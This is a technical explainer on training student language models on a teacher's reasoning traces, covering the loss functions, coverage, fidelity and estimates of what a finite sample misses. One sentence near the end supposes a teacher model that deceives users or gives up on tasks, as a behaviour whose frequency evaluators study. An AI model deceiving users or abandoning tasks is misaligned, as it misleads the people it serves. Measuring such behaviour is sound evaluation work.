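# Training a model on a teacher's reasoning traces: what a finite set of examples transfers and what it misses

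## What training on a teacher's reasoning traces involves

A language model can learn to reason by copying another model's worked solutions. A strong model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning on a large set of problems. A second and usually smaller model, the student, trains to predict that text. Researchers call this distillation. It is a form of behaviour cloning, an older technique from robotics in which engineers record what an expert did in each situation and train a model to predict the expert's action.

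Laboratories train models on a teacher's reasoning traces mostly to save money. A laboratory pays once for a strong reasoner, then transfers much of its skill to models that run on far cheaper hardware. But the student trains on a finite set of examples, so it can match the teacher on steps that appear in thousands of them and still fail on steps that appear twice or never.

### How a language model writes a trace

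Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model described in Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which is small enough for a home computer, has a list of 202,048 tokens. At each step, the model takes in the prefix, which is the problem plus everything written so far, and gives every token on the list a probability. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

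The policy is the rule that assigns next-token probabilities to each prefix. Strictly, it includes the sampling settings as well as the model's weights. For example, the common setting top-p = 0.95 drops the least likely tokens once the others account for 95% of the probability, so adding it changes the policy even though the weights stay the same.

A trace is the full text of a model's reasoning on one problem, including the answer. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek printed several in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In one, the problem is to find the whole number *n* for which the minimum of a sum of square roots is also a whole number. The model compares the sum to a path up a staircase, switches to calculus, and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289) for the minimum. It then writes "Wait, that seems too simplified.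 Let me check my steps" and goes through the derivation again. It ends with *n* = 12 and checks this by substitution. A student model is trained to reproduce all of this text, including the expressions of doubt and the repeated checks.

Write $x$ for the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the trace and $y_{<t}$ for those before step $t$. The probability that the teacher writes the whole trace is the product of the step probabilities:

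$$p_T(y \mid x) = p_T(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\, p_T(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\, p_T(y_L \mid x, y_{<L})$$

The teacher gives any particular long trace a tiny probability. If it gave each of 5,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole trace had a probability of about $10^{-229}$. In practice no long trace comes up twice, so memorised traces would be useless to the student. The student instead has to infer the teacher's policy from prefixes that it mostly sees once each.

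### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ so as to raise the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. For $N$ traces the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \log q_\theta\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

where $q_\theta$ is the student's policy. Each term is the log loss on one token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the student gave probability 0.9 costs 0.11, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. The surprising tokens therefore do most of the teaching: as Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, puts it, the student moves towards each token in proportion to how unlikely it was to write that token itself. The prefix in every term comes from the teacher's trace, even where the student would have gone another way.

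What does this loss aim at? The usual measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In words, take traces as the teacher writes them, ask how many times more probable each one is under the teacher than under the student, and average the logarithm. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. As the number of problems and traces grows without limit, the SFT loss per trace becomes

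$$\tfrac{1}{N}\mathcal{L}(\theta) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p_T)\big]$$

The last term, the teacher's entropy, measures how varied the teacher's own writing is. Nothing in the student can change it, so minimising the loss and minimising the forward KL come to the same thing. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, break the divergence down further, into a sum of next-token divergences averaged over prefixes that the teacher produces. (Reverse KL, which averages over the student's own traces, belongs to on-policy distillation.)

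The guarantee holds only in the limit. For example, suppose that at some prefix the teacher continues with "so" nine times in ten and with "wait" one time in ten. A student that assigns them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a divergence of about 0.14 there, while a student that gives "wait" no probability has an infinite divergence. Yet if every training trace that reaches this prefix happens to continue with "so", the student that never writes "wait" there has the lowest loss at that prefix. Real networks seldom go that far, because they share weights across prefixes and have been trained on "wait" elsewhere. This depends on how the network generalises, which the loss does not guarantee.

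The loss also does not depend on whether a trace reached the right answer, and in this sense the method is reward-free. A wrong trace updates the student's weights in the same way as a right one. But laboratories usually check answers before training, when they choose the data. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, describe the normal practice of comparing each trace with a known solution and discarding the failures. After this filtering, the student learns to copy the teacher as it behaves when it succeeds, and problems that the teacher always gets wrong drop out of the training set.

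Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts instead. In the main RL runs of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and fixed rules scored them for a correct answer and the required format. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A model can find solutions this way that nobody showed it, and training corrects mistakes it actually makes. But each attempt gets only one score for thousands of tokens. Lu compares RL to playing chess with no coach and hearing only who won, and distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. If all 16 attempts earn the same score, they provide no training signal, which is why Cetin and colleagues think RL suits models that already succeed some of the time. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training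 and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) explains that RL also takes more computation because it has to generate new attempts at every training step, whereas SFT can use a fixed dataset sampled once at the start.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

A trace records the token that the teacher wrote at each step and leaves out the probabilities of all the tokens it might have written. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, set out the two options while compressing translation models. In their word-level method the student trains on the teacher's whole next-token distribution at each position $t$, with a sum over every token $k$ in the vocabulary:

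$$-\sum_{t}\sum_{k} p_T(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log q_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The survey *KD4MT* (2026) also calls this soft distillation. In the sequence-level method, the teacher translates the training set and the student trains only on the resulting text.

SFT on reasoning traces descends from the sequence-level method, but the traces are normally random samples of the teacher's output. Kim and Rush instead used beam search, which looks for the teacher's single most probable output. In German-to-English translation, even the output it found had, on average, only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Training on that output alone doesn't show the student how often the teacher produces something else. Random samples reproduce those frequencies if there are enough of them, which is why Lu remarks that sampled sequences and full distributions lead to the same objective.

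A student learns the teacher's distribution much faster from full probabilities than from sampled traces. At a prefix where the teacher writes "wait" one time in ten, a single trace shows the student only one word, most likely "so", while the full distribution shows the 0.1 probability of "wait" immediately. But full probabilities don't add new prefixes, so the student still sees only those in the training text.

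Access to the teacher usually decides whether a student can train on the teacher's token probabilities or only on its text. Quanta Magazine pointed out that classic distillation requires access to the teacher's internals, while an outsider can still prompt a closed model and train on its answers. Storage is another obstacle, because the full set of probabilities takes 202,048 numbers for every token of text. When Meta trained Muse Glimmer on its larger model, Muse Spark, it kept only the 256 highest-scoring tokens at each position. This cutoff removes the teacher's least likely choices and biases the student. To correct for the bias, Meta spent the last 5% of pre-training on ordinary text prediction. The teacher's and student's vocabularies must also match, so Zhao and colleagues took their teachers and student from a single model family.

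### The DeepSeek-R1 distillation

Copying sampled traces became standard practice after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller students. The training set contained 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 of general material such as writing and translation. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only correct ones, discarding traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

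"Teacher" is slightly imprecise here, because the reasoning traces came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training, and part of the general material came from an older model, DeepSeek-V3.

The students were existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families. DeepSeek trained each for two or three passes over the data, without RL, although it expected RL to improve them substantially. The scores below are the percentages of single attempts that succeeded. AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems. GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

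| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
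| Qwen 32B, RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The gap between student and teacher depends heavily on the difficulty of the test, and also on how answers are scored. The smallest student trails R1 by 13 points on MATH-500 but by 51 on AIME, so MATH-500 alone would make the student seem far better than it is. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the 70B student scored 86.7%, the same as R1, though its single attempts scored ten points below R1's. Much of that shortfall came from scattered errors that voting could cancel out.

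The last row of the table shows DeepSeek's test of the alternative, which was to run RL directly on the 32B Qwen base model. The run lasted over 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, or more than five million attempts. The distilled model of the same size beat the resulting model on every benchmark, by 25.6 points on AIME. This is good evidence that distillation is the better choice when a strong teacher already exists. It is weaker evidence about RL in general, because it covers one recipe on one base model and because the teacher also had to be trained. DeepSeek reports that R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, including the time spent on an earlier RL-only version and on the data.

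A commentator quoted by Willison (2025) was most surprised that about 800,000 samples were enough to turn other models into reasoning models. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, later used fewer than 920 examples to train a model that outperformed both its base model and models trained by RL alone. Fine-tuning on a small set can also make a model worse, as it did when Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model on R1's traces for 1,000 difficult problems.

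### The method in late 2026

R1's scores are now out of date. On the 2026 AIME, Muse Glimmer scores 94.7%, and two open models of similar size, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, score 94.1% and 89.2%. Training on traces has also become one stage among several. Muse Glimmer learned first from Muse Spark's probabilities during pre-training, then from its traces by SFT. Later training used both on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote, and RL. Meta collected traces from many checkpoints across several of Muse Spark's RL runs, kept those whose reward passed a threshold, and then deleted the rewards from the text. SFT alone is still a practical choice for students of around 32 billion parameters, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), because good traces from large teachers already exist.

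The strongest teachers no longer show their reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats protecting exact traces as a safety measure. In the company's tests, exact traces made better training data than summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Other labs do seem to want to distill OpenAI's models, judging by The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*. A model can still be distilled when its traces are hidden. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained a 4B student on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the short reasoning summaries that its interface returns. The student's success rate on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks, rose from 7% to 48%.

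One reason a student can fall short of its teacher, with or without the full trace, is that some of the teacher's behaviour is missing from the sample. The behaviour may be too rare to have come up, a filter may have removed it, or it may have come at the end of a trace that was too long. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* gives 16,000 or 32,000 tokens as the typical cut-off in training. R1 used more than 18,000 tokens on the hardest contest problems, so the shorter limit removes the endings of those traces.

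A student can also fail to learn behaviour that is in the sample, and DeepSeek's results suggest how large the resulting gap can be. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune a 1.5B student and, on the way to R1, its own 671-billion-parameter base model. After this step, the large model scored within about two points of the finished R1 on each of the easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problem sets. The 1.5B student ended 49 points behind R1 on the same benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the large model's much greater prior knowledge, but a bigger sample would probably not have closed a gap like that. Anyone who trains such a student, or has to decide whether it can replace its teacher, therefore needs to find out which of the teacher's behaviours were missing from the sample and which were included but not learned.

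## Deciding what the student has to match

A student can differ from its teacher in ways that don't matter, such as writing "so" instead of "thus", or reaching the same answer with algebra instead of calculus. Other differences make a student useless for one purpose but leave it fit for another, so whoever trains or tests it has to choose a target first. The four main targets are the teacher's whole distribution over traces, its average score, its final answers, and enough coverage of good responses that repeated attempts find one.

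### The four targets

To match the teacher's distribution, the student has to write each trace about as often as the teacher does, mistakes included. The forward KL divergence measures the gap. So does total variation, which is the largest difference between the two models in the probability of any set $A$ of traces:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_T, q_\theta) = \max_A \big|p_T(A \mid x) - q_\theta(A \mid x)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p_T(y \mid x) - q_\theta(y \mid x)\big|$$

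If the total variation distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over traces is 0.05, their traces differ by at most five percentage points in how often they have any given property, such as a correct answer, an insult or a use of calculus.

Matching the teacher's expected score is less demanding. Let $r(x, y)$ be a score between 0 and $R$ that the student never sees in training. The value of a policy $\pi$ is its average score, and the student's regret is how far its value falls below the teacher's:

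$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big], \qquad \text{regret} = V_r(p_T) - V_r(q_\theta)$$

When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, value is accuracy. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that accuracy is the real aim of most fine-tuning. An olympiad problem can have many perfect solutions, and any one of them earns full marks.

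A student can also aim to give the same final answers as its teacher, right or wrong. This is different from matching the teacher's accuracy, because two models that each solve 80% of a test may agree on as few as 60% of the problems.

Coverage is a target for students that get many attempts. The typical attempt may be poor, as long as the student gives good responses enough probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k measures how often this happens.

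### Which target implies which

A student that matches the teacher's distribution meets the other three targets as well. For the expected score, the proof takes one line:

$$V_r(p_T) - V_r(q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y r(x,y)\big(p_T(y \mid x) - q_\theta(y \mid x)\big) \;\le\; R\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}(p_T, q_\theta)\big]$$

The sum is largest when the score is $R$ on every trace that the teacher writes more often than the student does and 0 on all others. The two sides are then equal, so a student that has to do well under every possible reward must match the teacher's whole distribution. A small KL divergence also guarantees small regret, because total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality).

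But a student can match the teacher's accuracy without matching its distribution over solutions. Suppose the teacher picks uniformly at random from 1,000 correct solutions to a problem, and the student always writes the same one of them. Both score 100%, but the total variation distance between their distributions is 0.999 and the KL divergence is infinite, because the student never writes the other 999.

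Matching the distribution can also take far more data than matching the score. With 100 questions and ten correct answers to each, a teacher could follow about $10^{301}$ perfectly accurate policies, even if it must choose evenly from some subset of the correct answers. A student has to find out which policy the teacher uses to copy its distribution, but only has to learn which answers are correct to match its score. Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to match the score grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, even where matching the distribution is impossible. However, their proof is for a different learning algorithm from the maximum likelihood used in SFT, which can fail in the same setting because the student may miss the teacher's acceptable answers on new questions.

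Agreement on final answers limits how far two models' accuracies can differ. If they agree on 97% of problems, the gap is at most three percentage points. When the models sample their answers, the fair comparison for the student's agreement with the teacher is the teacher's agreement with itself. A teacher that answers a problem with "12" in 70% of runs and "14" in the rest agrees with itself in only 58% of pairs of runs, and a perfect copy would agree with it at the same rate.

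### One decisive token

Training measures log loss one token at a time, and a small average can hide a large loss of score. The divergence between whole traces is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over the teacher's traces:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, q_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

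Consider a trace of 10,000 tokens in which one token decides success, for example the choice between two methods of which only one works. The teacher picks the right token with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.1. At every other position they agree exactly. The divergence of the whole trace is then the divergence at that one token:

$$0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 0.8 \log 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

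Averaged over the trace, this is about 0.00018 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). That is too small to notice on a loss curve, yet success falls from 90% to 10%. The total variation is 0.8, so the regret bound is 80 percentage points, exactly what the student loses.

The same divergence can also be harmless. Suppose the student matches the teacher at the decisive token, and each of the 10,000 positions also has a harmless choice between two synonyms. The teacher picks the first synonym 50% of the time and the student picks it 50.9% of the time. The divergence again adds up to about 1.76 nats. The total variation is about 0.65, so the bound would allow the success rate to fall by 65 points, but the rate doesn't change. The average log loss cannot distinguish between these two students.

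Log loss can also get worse while the score barely changes. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 120 invented facts. Between the fifth and twelfth passes over the data, its average log loss on new questions rose by 60%, but its failure rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A small number of tokens with very high loss caused most of the increase in average loss. In a second experiment, they trained students on the teacher's probabilities for children's stories. The student trained on only the teacher's five likeliest tokens at each step had the worst average loss, but a judge model gave its stories the highest rating, 2.06 out of 5, compared with 1.92 for the student trained on the full distribution.

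Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median loss alongside the mean, since the median followed quality more closely in both experiments. The median would not help with the decisive token, because teacher and student are identical at 9,999 of that trace's 10,000 positions and so have the same median loss. For long reasoning, the evaluation has to include the score itself.

### Coverage and repeated sampling

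The student in the decisive-token example is poor on a single attempt but useful on many. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.9^k$, which passes the teacher's 90% at 22 attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a general account of when this works. They define the coverage profile of a student at scale $M$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(p_T \,\|\, q_\theta) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim p_T}\left[\frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{q_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge M\right]$$

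The coverage profile at $M$ is the share of traces drawn from the teacher that the student is at least $M$ times less likely to write than the teacher is, so a lower value means better coverage. KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, while the profile measures how often that ratio is large. In the decisive-token example, the ratio is 9 on every successful trace, so the profile is 0.9 for any $M$ up to 9 and zero above that.

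Coverage matters because of best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes several attempts and a checker keeps the best one. Suppose attempts are scored between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half and the student makes at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ attempts, its best attempt scores on average at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below a single attempt by the teacher. In the example, with $M$ just above 9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 42 attempts guarantee an average score at most 0.1 below the teacher's, though the student needs only 16 to reach that level.

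Good coverage is also necessary in a worst-case sense. For any student and any number of attempts $k$, some reward exists under which the student's best attempt falls short of the teacher by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2k}$. One such reward gives credit only for traces that the student is at least $2k$ times less likely to write than the teacher. In $k$ attempts, the student then succeeds at most half as often as the teacher does in one. A less adversarial reward may not require good coverage. For example, a student that always writes the same correct solution can score 100% while covering almost none of its teacher's traces.

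KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee about repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_M \le \mathrm{KL}/\log(M/e)$, so coming within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher may take about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ attempts. For the decisive-token student, this estimate is 43 million attempts, but 16 are enough.

The paper's central result is that coverage generalises faster than log loss. Suppose a teacher gives a response one time in 10,000, and the response appears in none of the 5,000 training samples. A student that assigns it zero probability has an infinite KL divergence. Its coverage profile is only 0.0001, because the profile measures how often the teacher gives a response that the student fails to cover, regardless of how far the student's probability falls short.

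The proof for general models uses the same idea. Each training trace that the student underweights by a factor of $M$ costs it $\log M$ in log-likelihood. A student that did this on many traces would have a worse training loss than the teacher's own policy, so it could not be the one with the lowest loss. If the student chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the teacher's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $N$ training traces,

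$$\mathrm{Cov}_M \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log|\Pi| + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The length of the trace doesn't appear. The full theorem, which also handles infinite sets, splits the bound into two terms. One depends on the fine detail of the policies and shrinks as $1/\log M$, so coverage improves further when the student gets more attempts. The other reflects what the sample never showed and need not shrink with $M$. Chen and colleagues checked the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At the end of training the KL divergence was proportional to path length, while coverage was about the same for all three.

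The theorem assumes that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, which a small student may not be able to do. Chen and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails and maximum likelihood selects a policy with imperfect coverage, even though one with perfect coverage was available. The theorem also describes the policy with the lowest training loss, which real training may not find. In a simplified linear model, plain gradient descent does depend on length, and normalising the gradients removes this dependence.

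The theorem also doesn't guarantee that coverage keeps improving as the loss falls. In another of the graph experiments, 90% of the fine-tuning problems followed one rule and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not tell which rule a given problem followed. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage got worse in the second half as the model stopped using the rarer rule.

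Something similar happens in language models. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes SFT so that each batch skips the examples whose loss has already fallen most. On the programming test MBPP+, this gave a 7B model a pass@16 of 78.8%, against 74.7% with standard SFT, but lowered its pass@1 from 53.0% to 51.4%. Both measures rose on AIME problems, and neither changed much on a third mathematics test. After RL, the models with better coverage scored up to 3.9 points higher on single attempts.

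Training for coverage can lower single-attempt accuracy. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), fine-tuning on chains of training targets raised pass@100 by 7.9 to 12.3 points over the base model on three benchmarks. Longer chains did not improve coverage further and tended to lower pass@1.

Coverage is useful only with a way to recognise a good attempt. Because it is measured relative to the teacher, it doesn't guarantee success on problems the teacher never solves. It can also be stricter than necessary when only the final answer matters, so Chen and colleagues define an answer-level version, which compares the two models' total probabilities for each final answer, however they reach it.

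Anyone with access to the teacher's token probabilities can estimate the trace-level profile directly by sampling traces from the teacher, summing each model's token log-probabilities over each trace, and counting how often the gap between the two sums exceeds $\log M$. With a closed teacher, pass@k is the practical substitute.

### Accuracy and fidelity

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) were the first to distinguish clearly between a student's accuracy and how well it matches its teacher's predictions. They called the latter fidelity, and measured it by the share of test items on which both models rank the same label first and by the KL divergence between their predictions.

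The main experiments distilled image classifiers using the teacher's full probabilities. When teacher and student had the same architecture, adding training images raised fidelity but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher combined three networks and was much stronger than the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together, but a large gap in fidelity remained. Limited capacity could not be the main cause, since the gap also appeared in students the same size as their teachers.

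Stanton and colleagues also warn that agreement rises automatically with accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time must agree with a 95% accurate model on at least 70% of items, even if the two were trained independently, while a 55% accurate model can agree with it on at most 60%. To control for this, they distill another student from an independently trained teacher. If that student agrees with the original teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from both being right and is not evidence of copying.

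Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, partly revise this picture by varying the amount of data. They compared distilled students with students of the same design trained on the correct labels. On the image benchmark CIFAR-100, distillation added 25 points of accuracy with a tenth of the data but only 2 points with all of it. Across data sizes, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly with the gain in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. Some of that correlation may be the effect Stanton and colleagues describe, in which a more accurate student automatically agrees more often with an accurate teacher. Still, the result gives reason to expect fidelity and accuracy to rise together when data is scarce.

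The link looks weaker in language models that write out their reasoning. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled students of 0.5B to 7B parameters. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the correlation between a student's accuracy and the similarity of its reasoning to the teacher's was 0.01. On another arithmetic test, students that agreed more with the teacher's answers did worse. But the similarity score counts shared runs of words, so it misses the similarity when the same argument is worded differently. A training limit of 256 tokens also kept the reasoning far shorter than R1's.

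*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a 32B coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student used all the teacher's types of action, but its choices were more concentrated, with 0.41 bits less entropy. Its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns, compared with 19.3% for its failed runs. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed, but a difference of about one percentage point in a single pair of models supports this only very weakly.

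### Matching the target to the use

A student that gives each user one answer should match the teacher's expected score. Its developers should measure single-attempt accuracy on problems like those users will bring, including enough hard ones to reveal a gap between student and teacher. The student's traces don't need to resemble the teacher's. Laboratories that keep only correct traces have already given up on copying the teacher's full distribution.

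Coverage is the better target when software can check the attempts, as unit tests do for code, or when RL will follow. $k$ should then be close to the number of attempts the student will get. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1's training, the decisive-token student would succeed at least once in 81% of groups, so RL would have plenty of successes to reinforce. The same student would be a bad choice for answering medical questions, because nobody would check 16 answers and pick the best.

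Agreement on final answers matters when a student replaces its teacher in an already tested system, because new errors can break the system even if the total number of errors stays the same. Comparing the two models' answers problem by problem measures this agreement, and the teacher's agreement with itself across repeated runs provides the baseline.

The student has to match the teacher's full distribution when it stands in for the teacher in a study of the teacher's behaviour, such as how often it deceives a user or gives up on a task. Accuracy doesn't measure those frequencies. Stanton and colleagues make the same argument about well-calibrated confidence and robustness, which a student can lose while its accuracy improves. Since nobody can compare two models on every possible trace, an evaluator has to choose the behaviours that matter and compare how often each model shows them.

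## Estimating what a finite sample of traces leaves out

Some of the behaviours an evaluator cares about may be absent from the training traces altogether. Suppose the teacher shows a certain behaviour, such as testing a formula on a small case, in a share $p$ of its traces. One trace lacks it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent traces all lack it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

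For $p = 1/1000$ this is 37% at $n = 1{,}000$, 5% at $n = 3{,}000$ and about 1 in 22,000 at $n = 10{,}000$.

The formula assumes independent traces, and a dataset often has fewer of those than its size suggests. Suppose the behaviour comes up only on one type of problem, which makes up a thousandth of all problems. Ten traces on each of 1,000 problems give 10,000 traces, but there is still a 37% chance that none of the problems is of that type. Filtering can also make the behaviour rarer. If nine in ten of the traces with the behaviour end in a wrong answer, and the teacher rarely fails otherwise, then keeping only correct traces cuts $p$ from 1/1,000 to about 1/10,000. A set of 3,000 filtered traces then has a 74% chance of containing no example of the behaviour.

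### The rule of three

The same formula gives a limit on $p$ when a search of the traces finds nothing. The largest $p$ that would still produce zero sightings 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a behaviour appears in none of $n$ samples, its frequency is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. If someone searched DeepSeek's 804,745 training samples for a behaviour and found no example, that limit would be about 1 in 268,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is $4.6/n$.

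The limit applies to the teacher as prompted and filtered for that dataset, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of prompt. It also assumes that the search catches every instance. If the search catches only half of them, the limit rises to $6/n$. Finally, the limit covers one behaviour chosen in advance. A teacher may have thousands of behaviours that are each below the limit but together make up a large share of its traces.

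### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

Missing mass measures that share. Give each trace a label $i$, for example the main method it uses, and let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability of producing a trace with that label. The missing mass after $n$ traces is the total probability of the labels that have not come up:

$$M_n = \sum_{i\,\text{unseen}} p_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_n] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

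We can't directly compute the probability that the next trace has a label missing from the sample, because we don't know the unseen labels or their probabilities. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of labels seen exactly once, divided by the sample size $n$. Suppose we remove one trace from the sample and check whether its label appears among the other $n-1$. The label is missing from the others exactly when it occurs once in the full sample, so the share of such traces estimates how often the next trace will have an unseen label.

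Suppose a laboratory collects 1,000 geometry traces, each on a different problem. The main method is coordinates in 430 of them, similar triangles in 310, trigonometry in 180, areas in 60 and inversion in 12. Eight other methods appear once each. The estimated missing mass is 8/1,000, so about 0.8% of the teacher's future traces will use a method that isn't in the sample. Those traces could all use one missing method or be spread over a hundred. A count of eight also varies by about three from sample to sample, so the true figure could easily be 0.5% or 1.1%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites a guarantee that holds for any distribution, with an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors. At $n = 1{,}000$ that error is about three percentage points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful here.

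The estimate of what the sample leaves out depends on how the traces are labelled. Whole traces almost never repeat, so giving each distinct trace its own label produces an estimate close to 100%, which is correct but useless. Labelling traces by method, type of error or way of recovering from a dead end gives a more useful estimate.

### How slowly the missing mass shrinks

The value of more data depends on how the teacher's probability is spread across its methods. If a teacher uses $K$ methods equally often, the expected missing mass after $n$ traces is about $e^{-n/K}$, so cutting it tenfold takes about $2.3K$ more traces.

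Frequencies in language usually have a long tail instead. Let the method of rank $r$ have probability $p_r = c\,r^{-a}$ with $a > 1$. Its expected count in $n$ traces is $cn\,r^{-a}$, which falls to one at about rank $R = (cn)^{1/a}$. The sample contains most methods above that rank and misses most of those below it, so

$$M_n \approx \sum_{r > R} c\,r^{-a} \approx \frac{c}{a-1}\,R^{-(a-1)} \;\propto\; n^{-(a-1)/a}$$

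At $a = 1.5$ the exponent is $-1/3$, so cutting the missing mass tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. The same reduction takes 100 times as much data at $a = 2$ and 100 billion times as much at $a = 1.1$.

*Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives the same exponent for the error of a simple learner. It also fits power laws to learning curves, including one for a task based on the words of a real book. The fits were reasonably good, though the error fell faster than the fitted curves at larger sample sizes. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that researchers had independently found the formula earlier, in studies of people debugging, assembling and repairing things.

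A lab can estimate the exponent from data it already has by computing the Good–Turing estimate on a tenth of the traces and then on all of them. If the estimate falls from 8% at 1,000 traces to 3.7% at 10,000, the exponent is about $-1/3$. At that rate, reaching 0.8% would take about a million traces, and it would probably be cheaper to search for the rare methods deliberately.

### When unseen means unlearned

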